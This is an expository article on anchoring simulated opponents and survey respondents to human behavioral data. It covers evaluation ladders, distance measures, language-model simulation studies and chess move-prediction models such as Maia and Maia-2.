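# Anchoring simulated opponents to human behavioral data

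## What a simulated counterpart is and why human data are used to build it

A simulated counterpart is an artificial player that stands in for a human opponent, partner or participant. Some are a few lines of code that determine whether to cooperate in a laboratory game. Others are neural networks that play chess like a club player, or language models, the text-producing programs behind chatbots, that negotiate a price in ordinary English. Psychologists and economists use these players to try out an experiment before paying people to take part. Computer scientists use them as opponents and partners for AI agents (programs that take actions on their own to reach a goal) to estimate how an agent would fare with people.

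Results from a simulated counterpart are only as good as its resemblance to the people it replaces. Many researchers therefore build simulated counterparts from records of human behavior, such as chess games from public servers or choices from economics laboratories.

The prisoner's dilemma, a simple game, illustrates most of the ideas. Two players choose at the same time, without conferring, whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns nothing. In a single round, each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn less if they both defect than if they both cooperate. If the same pair plays ten rounds, each player can reward or punish the other's earlier choices, so trust and retaliation can affect what they choose.

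### Why researchers replace people with programs

The plainest reason to use simulated partners is cost. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) introduces artificial partners for Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own, because trials with people are expensive and hard to reproduce. Each candidate agent plays 1,000 games with these partners. Few groups of volunteers would play that many, or repeat them whenever a laboratory changed its agent. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021) also uses artificial partners as a cheap proxy for people, to choose which agents should go on to a human trial.

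Programs are also quick and repeatable. People tire, learn from one game to the next and leave, so two agents tested a month apart face different opponents even if the experimenter recruits from the same pool. A program with fixed settings has the same tendencies in every game, which makes the two agents' scores easier to compare. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, review other advantages that researchers have proposed. Simulated respondents do not tire during long questionnaires, and they might stand in for elites or small minorities who are hard to recruit.

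Simulated counterparts are also useful for tests that could harm human participants. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) uses scripted characters instead of vulnerable people to talk with the companion chatbot Replika about subjects that include self-harm and disordered eating. *SimAI* (2026) simulates vulnerable users to train clinicians and to examine how AI systems treat such users, but warns that both uses depend on whether the simulated psychology is valid. As an example of what testing with people can involve, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports nine experiments on manipulation by AI, with 10,101 participants in three countries, supervised by an ethics committee.

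### When the substitute does not play like a person

These savings are of little use if the simulated opponent makes mistakes that people don't. Suppose two agents are each tested against a simulated opponent in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. One agent always defects and the other always cooperates. If the opponent cooperates in every round, the defector scores 50 points and the cooperator 30, so the defector looks like the better strategist. If the opponent instead cooperates in the first round and then copies the agent's previous move, the defector earns 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14, while the cooperator still earns 30. The ranking reverses, although neither agent has changed, because the first test measured how well an agent exploits a weakness that people may not have.

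The same thing can happen in conversation. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase "easy mode" for what a customer-service agent gets when the simulated customer volunteers every detail at once and never loses patience. "Sim2Real gap" is a robotics term for the difference between a simulated training ground and the physical world. A simulated opponent can also make a good agent look clumsy by punishing what people would overlook. One check, used in *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), is to swap the language model that plays the customer and see whether the agent's score changes. If it does, the score depends partly on the simulated customer.

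Another problem is that agents that practice against a simulated player may learn that player's quirks. To guard against this, *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) splits its human recordings in two and builds a model of human play from each half, so that the agent can train with one model and be tested with the other. This keeps the agent from benefiting from quirks that only one model has, but it can still benefit from quirks that both share. Some tests involve no people. The scores in *SidConArena* (2026), a bargaining game for AI agents, come from games that the agents play among themselves, and the paper acknowledges that human players might exploit an agent's biases or adapt to its bargaining style.

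### Policies, populations and language models

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each available action in each situation. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, a player might cooperate with probability 0.9 after a round in which both players cooperated, and with probability 0.3 after any other round. A complete policy would also give a probability for the first round. Policies use probabilities because two people often act differently in the same situation, and the same person may act differently from one time to the next.

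A population is the group a counterpart is meant to represent, such as adults who sign up for paid online studies or chess players of a certain strength. A simulated population is a set of policies, each assigned a share of the players.

When the counterpart is a language model, its behavior depends partly on how it was trained. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes base models from post-trained models. A base model has learned only to predict the next word in a very large body of text. A post-trained model is a base model that has been trained further toward another objective, such as following users' requests or reasoning to correct answers. The chatbots most people know are post-trained. Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which changes the numbers inside the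 model that determine its output. Companies fine-tune base models to make assistants, and psychologists can use the same technique with records of human choices.

### What anchoring to human data means

A designer can take a simulated counterpart's policy from game theory, among other sources. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, a player who cares only about points defects in the last round because no round follows it. Both players can foresee this, so they have no reason to cooperate in round nine either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. The resulting policy is to always defect, yet people often cooperate. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) describes this discrepancy as one between normative theories of how people should act and descriptive accounts of how they do act. It also distinguishes playing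 a game from predicting its players. A program that plays exactly at equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing strategy alone, would predict people badly wherever they depart from equilibrium.

Self-play, in which a program trains against copies of itself, produces strong players in many games. In cooperative games, however, the copies tend to settle on private conventions that an outsider cannot follow, so Dizdarević and colleagues use human records. Another option is to tell a post-trained language model to behave like a person, but how closely it resembles one then depends on what it learned from text and how its training as an assistant changed that.

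Anchoring a counterpart to human data means using recorded human choices to set its policy or to limit how far the policy can stray. Researchers have five main methods. The most direct is behavioral cloning, which trains a model to give high probability to the actions people took in recorded situations. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) does this with games from an online chess server. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021), a program plans ahead for reward but is penalized for departing from an anchor policy, which is a policy learned from human data. The regularization strength (λ) sets the weight of the penalty. For simple games, researchers can fit a formula with a few parameters to the choices people made in past experiments, as *Predicting Human Cooperation* (Nay and Vorobeychik, 2016) does for the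 repeated prisoner's dilemma. With a language model, they can search for the prompts that make its answers best match human data, without changing the model itself. *General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2025) takes this approach. They can also fine-tune the model on a large collection of experiments, as *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024) does with 160 of them.

### Predicting the next choice and playing the whole game

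Two abilities go by the name of "simulating people". Next-choice prediction is forecasting one choice at a time, given the person's real earlier choices. In free-running simulation the model produces the whole sequence, and its input holds only its own earlier choices and their results. In round four of a prisoner's dilemma the difference looks like this:

- Next-choice prediction: the person really played cooperate, cooperate, defect, and the model forecasts the person's fourth choice from those three.
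- Free-running simulation: the model itself played cooperate, cooperate, cooperate, and it makes its own fourth choice from those three.

A model can predict a person's next choice well but simulate that person badly when it plays by itself. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, illustrate this with a rule that only repeats the last choice. The same rule can be applied to a person who cooperates for five rounds, loses patience with a defecting opponent, and defects for the other five. From round two onward, the rule predicts eight of the nine choices correctly, missing only the switch in round six. But if it plays by itself after a cooperative opening, it cooperates to the end, whatever the opponent does. Its predictions were accurate because each was based on the person's actual last choice, whereas in free-running play the rule has only its own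 choices to repeat. An odd choice in round two also changes how the opponent responds in round three, so errors can build on one another.

Namazova and colleagues use the terms "predictive performance" and "generative performance", and call free-running tests "open-loop". A simulated opponent for an AI agent must be able to run in this free-running mode.

### Individuals, averages and spread

Likeness to people can also mean several things, even when the test is settled. If twenty people play ten rounds each, and ten of them always cooperate while the other ten always defect, the average rate of cooperation is one half. A simulated player that tosses a fair coin in every round matches that average but resembles nobody in the group. It cooperates in all ten rounds only about once in a thousand games, while half of the people do so.

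Twenty simulated players, ten who always cooperate and ten who always defect, match both the average and the spread of a human population split the same way. But they do not predict what a particular participant will do, which is what matching an individual requires. In a one-round game, this group would look the same as one whose players each cooperate at random half the time, since about half of each group would cooperate. Telling the two groups apart takes several choices from each player.

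The kind of simulated counterpart a researcher needs depends on the purpose. Hullman and colleagues describe "digital twins", models that receive one person's earlier survey answers or interview transcripts and predict how that person would respond. In chess, *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) likewise distinguishes models of everyone at a given skill level from models of one named player. Someone testing an AI negotiator has little use for twins but needs a wide range of simulated opponents, because an agent that does well against the average opponent may still do badly against the one in ten who is stubborn.

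### A ladder of out-of-sample tests

A model with enough adjustable parts can reproduce the data used to build it without capturing anything general. Researchers therefore usually test a model out of sample, on people, situations or games that were not used to build it. How much such a test shows depends on how different the new data are from the old. Manning and Horton give the example of a dictator game, in which one player alone decides how to share $20 with another. If people in the experiment gave between $6 and $9, a language model instructed to offer a random amount in that range will match them, however the researcher divides the participants into a group for building and a group for testing. In a game with only $5 to share, that instruction fails because every offer would exceed the total. An instruction such as "you are self-interested but fair" might still work. Economists call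 predicting behavior in a new setting of this kind out-of-domain prediction. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) defines a model's transfer error by how well it performs on data from a new domain.

The distances can be arranged in order. Suppose researchers have recorded 200 people, in 100 pairs, playing the ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above.

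1. New people in the same task. The researchers build the counterpart from 180 of the players and compare it with the remaining 20, who played the same ten rounds for the same payoffs.
2. New situations in the same game. Each round has four possible outcomes, so a pair can reach round ten by 262,144 different histories, nearly all of them absent from the records. The researchers might set aside every game in which a player defected three times and then turned cooperative, and test the counterpart on how the other player responded.
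3. A variant of the game. Instead of stopping after ten rounds, the game continues after each round with probability 0.9. It still lasts ten rounds on average, but nobody knows which round is the last, and so nobody can save a defection for it.
4. A new kind of game. The counterpart, built from nothing but prisoner's dilemmas, has to divide a sum of money with another player by alternating offers.
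5. A new opponent in free-running play. The counterpart plays all ten rounds against an AI agent that did not exist when the researchers made their recordings, and they compare the course of those games with what happens when people play the same agent.

The boundaries between rungs are not sharp. Binz and colleagues test Centaur on a familiar task with a new cover story, magic carpets instead of spaceships, which probably counts as a variant although only the words differ. Nay and Vorobeychik use thirty versions of the prisoner's dilemma that differ in payoffs, expected length, and the chance that a player's choice flips by accident. They set aside one version at a time and test their model on it both by predicting the next choice and by simulating whole games, so the testing method can vary on the lower rungs too.

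The fifth rung is the highest, even though its game is an old one, because an unfamiliar agent can steer play into histories that no recorded person faced, where the counterpart's own earlier mistakes also affect what happens next. The rungs are ordered by distance from the human data, and success on one does not guarantee success on another. A counterpart that bargains convincingly could still mishandle the tenth round of a prisoner's dilemma.

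Language models add a complication at every level because they may have read about a published experiment during training. A game that is missing from the researcher's data could therefore still be familiar to the model. Manning and Horton consider it impossible in practice to build a test set from existing data that is certain to avoid this problem. They therefore define a large family of new games in advance, draw some at random, and have people play them.

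## Measuring how closely a simulated population matches a real one

A researcher has to measure numerically how closely a simulation matches people, however far the test is from the original data. The choice of measure matters because it can change which of two simulations ranks as the closer match.

### Five measures on one set of choices

Suppose 100 people each receive $4 and may give $0, $1 or $2 of it to a stranger. Fifty give nothing, 30 give $1 and 20 give $2. Models A and B both predict too many people giving nothing, but A predicts too few giving $1 and B predicts too few giving $2. We can compare the models with two crude rules, one predicting that nobody gives anything and the other that all three amounts are equally likely.

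| Prediction | $0 / $1 / $2 | Top-1 accuracy | NLL | KL divergence | Total variation | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true shares | 0.5 / 0.3 / 0.2 | 50% | 1.030 | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| Model A | 0.6 / 0.2 / 0.2 | 50% | 1.060 | 0.030 | 0.10 | $0.10 |
| Model B | 0.6 / 0.3 / 0.1 | 50% | 1.077 | 0.047 | 0.10 | $0.20 |
| Nobody gives | 1 / 0 / 0 | 50% | infinite | infinite | 0.50 | $0.70 |
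| Equally likely | ⅓ / ⅓ / ⅓ | 33% | 1.099 | 0.069 | 0.17 | $0.30 |

Top-1 accuracy is how often a model's most probable action is the one the person took. Four of the five predictions give $0 the highest probability, so each is right for 50 people in 100, including the rule that predicts nobody gives. The measure ignores every probability except the largest.

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) depends on the probability q that the model gave to each person's actual choice xᵢ:

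NLL = −(1/n) Σ ln q(xᵢ)

A confident mistake raises the NLL much more than a hesitant one, and the NLL is infinite if a person does something the model gave zero probability. Even predicting the true shares gives an NLL of 1.030 here, because people differ from one another. An NLL of 1.060 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing this minimum, and NLLs from different games are not comparable.

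KL divergence removes the floor. With p(x) as the share of people who chose x,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ p(x) ln [p(x)/q(x)]

For Model A this is 1.060 − 1.030 = 0.030. The order of the two distributions matters. The divergence from people to the rule that nobody gives is infinite, but the divergence from that rule to people is 0.693.

Total variation distance is the same in both directions and easier to picture:

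TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

A value of 0.10 means that 10 of every 100 predicted choices would have to change for the two distributions to match. Models A and B tie, although A's misplaced choices are off by $1 and B's are off by $2.

Wasserstein distance takes this into account. It is the least total distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. For options in equal steps of size d,

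W(P, Q) = d Σ |F_P(x) − F_Q(x)|

where F(x) is the share of choices at or below x. For Model B the cumulative shares at $0 and $1 are 0.6 and 0.9, against 0.5 and 0.8 for people, so the distance is $0.20. The measure needs a meaningful scale, which dollars provide and a list of political parties does not. It also gives no hint of whether the trouble lies in the average or in the spread.

### Two populations that cooperate equally often

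Any of these measures can fail if the researcher applies it to the wrong unit. The earlier population, in which half the people always cooperate and half never do, has the same 50% cooperation rate as a population of coin-flippers. If a researcher pools all the choices from ten rounds, the KL divergence, total variation and Wasserstein distance between the two are therefore all zero. But everyone in the first population makes the same choice in all ten rounds, compared with about 0.2% of the coin-flippers (2 of the 1,024 possible sequences).

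Comparing whole sequences shows that the two populations differ. Total variation rises to 0.998, and the KL divergence from the first population to the second is 6.24. If the researcher counts each player's cooperative rounds, the Wasserstein distance is about 3.8 rounds.

Next-choice NLL also detects it, provided the model can use each player's earlier choices. On the constant players, a coin-flip model has an NLL of 0.69 in every round, whereas a model that matches the population has an NLL of 0.69 in the first round and zero afterwards. The excess over the nine later rounds is again 6.24, because the KL divergence between whole sequences always equals the excess next-choice NLL summed over the rounds. Small excesses therefore add up. An average excess of 0.02 per choice comes to 0.2 over ten rounds, which allows a total variation distance of up to 0.32 between the distributions of whole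 games (by Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(KL/2)). This limit holds only if histories are as common as they were among the recorded people, and a new opponent can produce a different mix of histories.

Surveys raise the same problem. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) found that language models reproduced several patterns in people's ratings of political content. The study did not evaluate how well the models matched individual responses, and it cautions that a model may diverge widely on these while still matching the overall distribution.

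### Uniform guessing as a zero point

A distance of 0.10 could be good or bad, depending on how hard the question is. One remedy is to compare it with the distance for a guesser who treats all options alike. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, built a benchmark around this idea, with the score

S = 100 × (1 − TV(P, Q) / TV(P, U))

where U gives every option the same probability. A perfect match scores 100 and uniform guessing scores 0. In the giving example, Models A and B both score 40, and the rule that nobody gives scores −200. The formula breaks down when people themselves split evenly, because the denominator is then zero, so the benchmark divides by the average distance across all questions in a dataset.

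SimBench combines 20 datasets of multiple-choice questions, including opinion surveys, personality tests, gambles and moral dilemmas, with participants from more than 130 countries. A model receives a question and a description of a group, and predicts what share of the group chose each answer. The best of 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80, about the same as Models A and B. Most models scored below 20, and ten did worse than uniform guessing.

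Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from February 2025 and much stronger models have since replaced it, so its score doesn't indicate the current limit. Larger models generally scored higher, and across eight models, scores correlated strongly (0.94) with results on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Both trends suggest that newer models could do better. However, Claude's score fell slightly, to 39.46, when it was allowed to reason before answering.

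Scores varied widely between tasks. Models did best on opinions and self-descriptions, and worse on choices between gambles and on moral dilemmas, which are closer to what a simulated player has to do. On questionnaires about manipulativeness and conspiracy beliefs, even leading models often scored below zero. Post-training raised scores on questions where people mostly agree and lowered them where people are most divided. Hu and colleagues also asked about narrower groups, using questions selected because groups differ on them, and five leading models scored between 1.3 and 4.6 points lower on average. The largest drop was 9.9 points, for groups defined by religious practice.

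The measured match also depends on how a researcher obtains the model's distribution. For post-trained models, SimBench asks for percentages, such as 30% for one option and 70% for the other. *BehaviorBench* (2026) compares such stated distributions with those built by prompting a model repeatedly and pooling its answers. Most general-purpose models were more accurate when they stated the distribution. Centaur, the model fine-tuned on psychology experiments, ranked second on pooled answers and last on stated ones. A simulated opponent has to make moves, so the relevant test is whether its pooled choices are humanlike, which a high SimBench score does not guarantee. SimBench also uses only single, self-contained questions, so it could not distinguish the coin-flippers from the constant players.

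### Reproducing an effect without the spread

Many researchers use an easier test: whether simulated participants show the same effect as people, such as ordering more stock under one payment scheme than another. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) applied both this test and the Wasserstein distance to nine experiments in operations management, which deals with inventories, auctions, queues and supply chains. Eleven post-trained language models received instructions adapted from the human studies, which typically told them to act as a manager and maximize profit. An effect counted as reproduced if it had the same direction as in people and a p-value below 0.01.

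The larger models did well by that standard. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen, an open model, reproduced seven of the nine experiments, while the 7-billion-parameter version reproduced three.

A simulation can pass a test by erring in the same directions as people, even if the sizes of its errors are very different. In one forecasting experiment, people reacted too strongly to recent errors when conditions were stable and too weakly when they were unstable. On the study's measure of reaction strength, the ideal values were 0 in stable conditions and 0.94 in unstable ones. People averaged 0.59 and 0.89, while GPT-4 averaged 0.16 and 0.33. GPT-4 passed because its errors were in the same directions, but its underreaction in unstable conditions was about twelve times as large as people's.

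All the models' distributions differed substantially from people's. In one inventory task, people's orders covered a wide range, while those of four strong models clustered on a few values. For the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, another open model, the mismatch in spread accounted for more than 70% of the Wasserstein distance in four experiments. Asking this model to explain its reasoning first mainly shifted its average, and made the overall match worse in some experiments. Adjusting the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, and related sampling settings improved the match more consistently.

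Experiments with several interacting players were harder to reproduce. In a queueing game, some buyers know whether a product is good, and the others have to infer it from the length of the wait. A long wait suggests that informed buyers wanted the product, and a short one that they didn't. None of the 11 models reproduced both inferences. Some failed because their simulated informed buyers chose so erratically that the queue no longer carried reliable information. The smallest LLaMA model made the payoff-maximizing choice in that role only 39% of the time. Simulating one role badly can therefore make it hard to tell how well a model simulates the others.

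Reproducing human effects is also weaker evidence of a match if the model finds effects where the human studies found none. Hullman and colleagues cite a replication of 156 psychology and management experiments in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people.

### Agreement between people and the noise ceiling

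Two samples of people from the same population differ by chance, and the distance between them shows how much mismatch to expect. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) used questionnaire answers from 85 people about whether the world is just. Random halves of this group were typically 0.05 apart in Wasserstein distance, adjusted for the range of possible scores. Samples simulated by language models were on average 0.19 from the human data, although the best were as close to it as the two halves were to each other. Zhang and colleagues also use the distance between human datasets, in their case from different laboratories, as a benchmark.

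The noise ceiling is the best score any model could reach, given how much people themselves vary. In the giving example, a model that knows nothing about individuals cannot exceed 50% top-1 accuracy or get below an NLL of 1.030. For correlations, researchers often estimate the ceiling from people's agreement with one another. *The Grounding Gap* (2026), which compares how people and language models understand abstract words, uses the correlation between two independent panels of raters. If only half-panels are available, the Spearman-Brown formula estimates the agreement between full ones:

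r_full = 2 r_split / (1 + r_split)

A correlation of 0.60 between half-panels implies a correlation of 0.75 between full panels. *The Grounding Gap* treats 0.75 as the highest correlation a noiseless model could reach with a panel. That is slightly too strict, because both panels contain noise and such a model would contain none. Under standard test theory, its correlation with a panel would be the square root of 0.75, or about 0.87. The 0.75 figure estimates how well a second group of people would match the first, and a very good model could exceed it.

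The obvious benchmark for a model of an individual is how consistently that person answers the same questions at different times. Hullman and colleagues describe simulations that Park and others built from interviews with 1,000 people. The simulations reproduced these people's answers to a large social survey 85% as accurately as the people themselves did when they retook it two weeks later.

### Statistical models as competitors

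A language model may easily beat uniform guessing and still do no better than a much simpler method using the available data. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, tested this on a 68-question survey of 263 Lithuanian employees about work performance, engagement and attitudes to change. They gave 37 language models profiles of 100 employees, with details such as age, education and role, and had the models answer as each person. The main baseline was a Gaussian copula, a statistical model that reproduces how often people chose each answer and how answers to different questions correlate, without any information about what the questions mean.

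The study combines five comparisons into a score from 0 to 1. It compares the distribution of answers, the correlations between them, the internal consistency of a scale, an indirect effect of attitudes on performance through engagement, and differences between demographic groups. The real answers of the 100 employees scored 0.886 against the full sample. A copula fitted only to the other 163 employees scored 0.824, and the best language model, MiniMax-M3, scored 0.814.

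The copula used real answers to the same questionnaire, while the language models saw only profiles. That advantage is unfair if the goal is to simulate a survey that nobody has taken, because there would be no answers to fit a copula to. It matters less for anchored simulation, where the researcher has human data by definition. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also showed models some real people's answers in the prompt, but this did not close the gap. The ranking at the top, however, depends on how the five parts are weighted. With more weight on the indirect effect and group differences, the best language model scores 0.80 and the copula 0.70.

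Like the coin-flippers, a second statistical baseline draws each answer independently, using the human frequencies for that question. It scored 0.997 for the distribution of answers and 0.011 for the correlations between them, because its simulated people had no consistent attitudes.

The language models' simulated employees gave answers that varied too little from question to question, with a standard deviation of 0.79 scale points against 1.19 for people. A simple classifier could distinguish every model's answers from human ones almost perfectly, but it did no better than chance at distinguishing the copula's. A regression fitted to human data explained 28% of the variation in other employees' performance scores, whereas regressions fitted to the models' data predicted those scores worse, on average, than always guessing the mean. The pooled model data also contained significant indirect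 effects on four of seven paths where people showed none.

The average of all 37 models' answers scored only 0.560, lower than any individual model, because averaging removed much of the variation between simulated people.

### How analysts' choices change the verdict

A researcher who simulates participants has to choose a model, a temperature, the prompt wording and the personal details to include. Cummins simulated the 85 people described above using 252 combinations of these choices. The real participants had also rated their gut feelings toward Black and white Americans, and a preference score based on those ratings correlated with belief in a just world at 0.26. The simulated correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. The most accurate setup used GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1 and gave 0.24. Changing only the temperature gave 0.00 at 0.5 and −0.18 at 1.5.

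No setup was best at everything. The setups that ranked participants more accurately on belief in a just world tended to be worse at recovering the correlation between the two measures.

Some of this variation would have appeared with people too, because there were only 85 participants. When Cummins repeatedly split them in half, the correlation in one half differed from that in the other by a median of 0.24, while the simulations differed from the human result by 0.26. The typical simulation was therefore nearly as good a guide as a second small human sample. But in 99.7% of the splits, at least one simulation setup came closer than the human half did, so a researcher who tries enough setups and selects the best can almost always report a success.

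The problem persists with larger samples. Cummins also revisited a well-known study that used GPT-3 to simulate American survey respondents, using data from 500 people and 66 setups. The original simulation's pattern of associations between survey answers correlated at 0.72 with the human pattern. Among the 53 setups that produced usable data, the correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. In the Lithuanian survey, presenting employees' profiles as a paragraph, with two fewer details, changed the ranking of the models considerably, and the two rankings correlated at only 0.51.

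Cummins recommends choosing the measure of success in advance, selecting a setup on one part of the human data and testing it on another. With the 85 participants, the setup that looked best on the first half matched the human correlation almost exactly (0.169 against 0.165). On the second half, it gave a correlation of −0.02, while the human correlation was 0.357. With the 500 survey respondents, the best setup's result fell only from 0.877 to 0.804. Splitting the data can reveal that a setup matched by luck, but selecting a good setup requires a large enough human sample.

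### What a claim about people requires

Researchers usually validate a simulation by showing that it resembles people in one setting, then rely on it in a related setting where they have no human data. Hullman and colleagues call this heuristic validation. They consider it useful for exploration, such as finding confusing instructions or deciding which experiment to run first, but insufficient for confirming a hypothesis about people.

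The first of their argument's two conditions is that the model must not have seen the relevant scenarios in training. Manning and Horton avoid this requirement by drawing games at random from a predefined family, so the result applies to the whole family even if the model has memorized some of the games.

The second condition, that the model's errors do not distort the quantity the researcher wants to estimate, is harder to meet. High accuracy does not ensure it. Suppose a model predicts donations slightly too high for one party's voters and slightly too low for the other's. The errors may cancel in the overall average, but they bias the estimated difference between the parties. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration in which labels that were 90% accurate produced a bias of about 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. To be certain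 that no such errors exist, a researcher would need to know enough about people to do without the simulation.

They therefore favor statistical calibration, which uses a human sample to correct the simulated data. In one version, prediction-powered inference, the estimate of an average is

human average − c × (average prediction for the same people − average prediction for a larger group)

Suppose the 100 people in the giving example gave $0.70 on average, and a model predicted averages of $0.60 for them and $0.64 for 1,000 others from the same population. With c = 1, the corrected estimate is 0.70 − (0.60 − 0.64) = $0.74. A constant prediction error cancels because it affects both groups equally. The researcher sets c to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the predictions are useless, c shrinks toward zero and the estimate approaches the human average. The method does not require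 accurate predictions, but both groups must come from the same population and the model must not have been trained on the human sample.

The gains so far are modest. In a study of moral dilemmas, adding 100,000 predicted decisions to 10,000 human ones gave at most the precision of 11,275 human decisions. Calibration also corrects only the estimate, not the simulated players, so someone who needs an opponent for an AI agent still has to build one that behaves like a person.

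## Learning to copy human moves from game records

Chess is the best-documented case of behavioral cloning, in which a model learns to copy recorded human actions. People have played billions of games on Lichess, a free chess server that publishes every move along with the players' ratings and remaining clock time. A player's rating goes up with wins and down with losses. The average on Lichess is about 1500, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent wins roughly 75% of the time.

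### From a game record to a move

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, used these records to build Maia, a program that predicts the move a person would make, whether or not it is a good one. They first removed the fastest games and any moves made with under 30 seconds left, since people in a hurry often move almost at random. For testing, they also skipped each player's first five moves, because many people memorize their openings.

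The program must then turn each position into numbers. Maia-2, a later version, uses 18 grids of 64 squares. Twelve grids mark where each side's pawns, knights, bishops, rooks, queens and kings stand, and the other six record whose turn it is and which special moves are still allowed. If Black is to move, the program mirrors the board so the network always processes the position from the mover's side.

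From these grids, a neural network computes a score s(a) for every possible move a. The program drops the illegal moves and converts the remaining scores into probabilities:

q(a) = exp(s(a)) / Σ exp(s(b))

where the sum runs over all legal moves b. These probabilities are the network's policy.

Training compares these probabilities with the move the person played. The cross-entropy loss for one position is −ln q(the move played), and its average over many positions is the NLL. The loss is 0.51 if the network gave the move played a probability of 0.6, and 2.30 if it gave 0.1. After each batch of 1,024 positions, the training program adjusts the network's parameters slightly to lower the loss. Each Maia network went through 400,000 such steps, or about 410 million positions.

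This loss rewards matching how often people play each move, whether or not the move helps them win. Suppose 100 people reach the same position, and 60 capture a knight, 30 retreat and 10 lose their queen by mistake. The loss is lowest when the network gives these moves probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so a perfect clone would make the blunder as often as people do. In practice, most positions after the opening occur only once, so the network has to estimate these frequencies from similar positions.

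To play, the program can take the most probable move or draw one at random according to the probabilities. A temperature setting T adjusts between these options by making the chance of each move proportional to q(a)^(1/T). At T = 1 the probabilities are unchanged, and as T approaches 0 the program plays its top choice every time. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) introduces several versions of a chess model called Allie, including one that samples at a temperature of 1 and one that always takes the top move.

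### A separate network for each level of skill

Before Maia, chess sites usually made a beatable opponent by limiting how far ahead a strong engine could search. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested whether engines weakened this way make the same moves as weaker people. They ran Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, at 15 search depths. Its choices matched human moves between 33% and 41% of the time. Every version matched strong players more often than weak ones, so even if a weakened engine loses as often as a beginner, it makes different mistakes.

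Maia consists of nine networks, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900. Each learned from 12 million games between players in its band. Its input included the current position and the last six moves by each player. The test games came from December 2019, which the researchers had kept out of the training data. The networks' peak top-1 accuracies ranged from 50.8% (the 1100 network) to 52.9% (the 1900 network). Each was most accurate on players near its own band and steadily less accurate on players further from it, so the networks learned something specific to each level.

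### One network for all ratings

Nine separate networks can make inconsistent predictions. In one puzzle with a checkmate available in a single move, the 1100 network found it and the 1700 network did not. Real players improve more smoothly. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses a single network that takes both players' ratings as input. It sorts ratings into 11 bands and represents each band by 128 learned numbers, which change how much weight the network gives to different features of the position. The bands share all other parameters, so games at one level also improve the predictions for neighboring levels.

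Tang and colleagues trained Maia-2 on 169 million rapid games (roughly 8 to 15 minutes per player), which contain 9.1 billion positions. They gave extra weight to the rare games between players of very different strength. The network has no information about earlier moves. Its top-1 accuracy was 53.25%, compared with 51.39% for the best single Maia network on the same positions. When trained only on the games available to Maia, it reached 52.74%, so about three quarters of the improvement came from the new design and the rest from more data.

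The probabilities also improved. Perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the NLL, fell from 4.67 to 4.07, roughly the difference between guessing the human move from 4.7 equally likely moves and from 4.1. In 27% of positions, the probability of the correct move rose with every step up in rating, compared with 1% for Maia. Changing the mover's rating altered the predicted move up to 22% of the time, and changing the opponent's rating altered it up to 6%.

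### Adding earlier moves and the clock

A perfect player needs almost nothing beyond the current position to choose a move. People also follow plans and habits that show in their earlier moves, and they play differently when time is short. Two models from 2026 use some of this information.

Monroe and colleagues built Maia-3 with their Chessformer design. It predicts a player's move from the current position and the seven before it. It learned from blitz games, which last about 3 to 8 minutes per player, played between January 2023 and July 2025. On 884,049 positions from blitz games played in 2022, it predicted the player's move 57.1% of the time, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2. The comparison puts Maia-2 at a disadvantage because it learned from rapid games. Lichess rates the two speeds separately, and a player rated 1800 in rapid is considerably weaker than one rated 1800 in blitz, so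 Maia-2 had learned to predict the moves of somewhat weaker players than those in the test.

*Otter* (Kumar, 2026) describes a smaller model that takes as input the last 20 moves, the time control and the time remaining. Trained on 117 million rapid games, it reached 55.23%.

| Model | Training games | Test games | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia | 12 million for each of nine networks | December 2019, best rating band for each network | 50.8–52.9% |
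| Maia-2 | 169 million rapid games | December 2019, average of three rating groups | 53.25% |
| Maia-2 | the same | 2022 blitz | 52.0% |
| Maia-3 | blitz games from January 2023 to July 2025 | 2022 blitz | 57.1% |
| Otter | 117 million rapid games from 2024 | February 2025 rapid, average of 11 rating bands | 55.23% |
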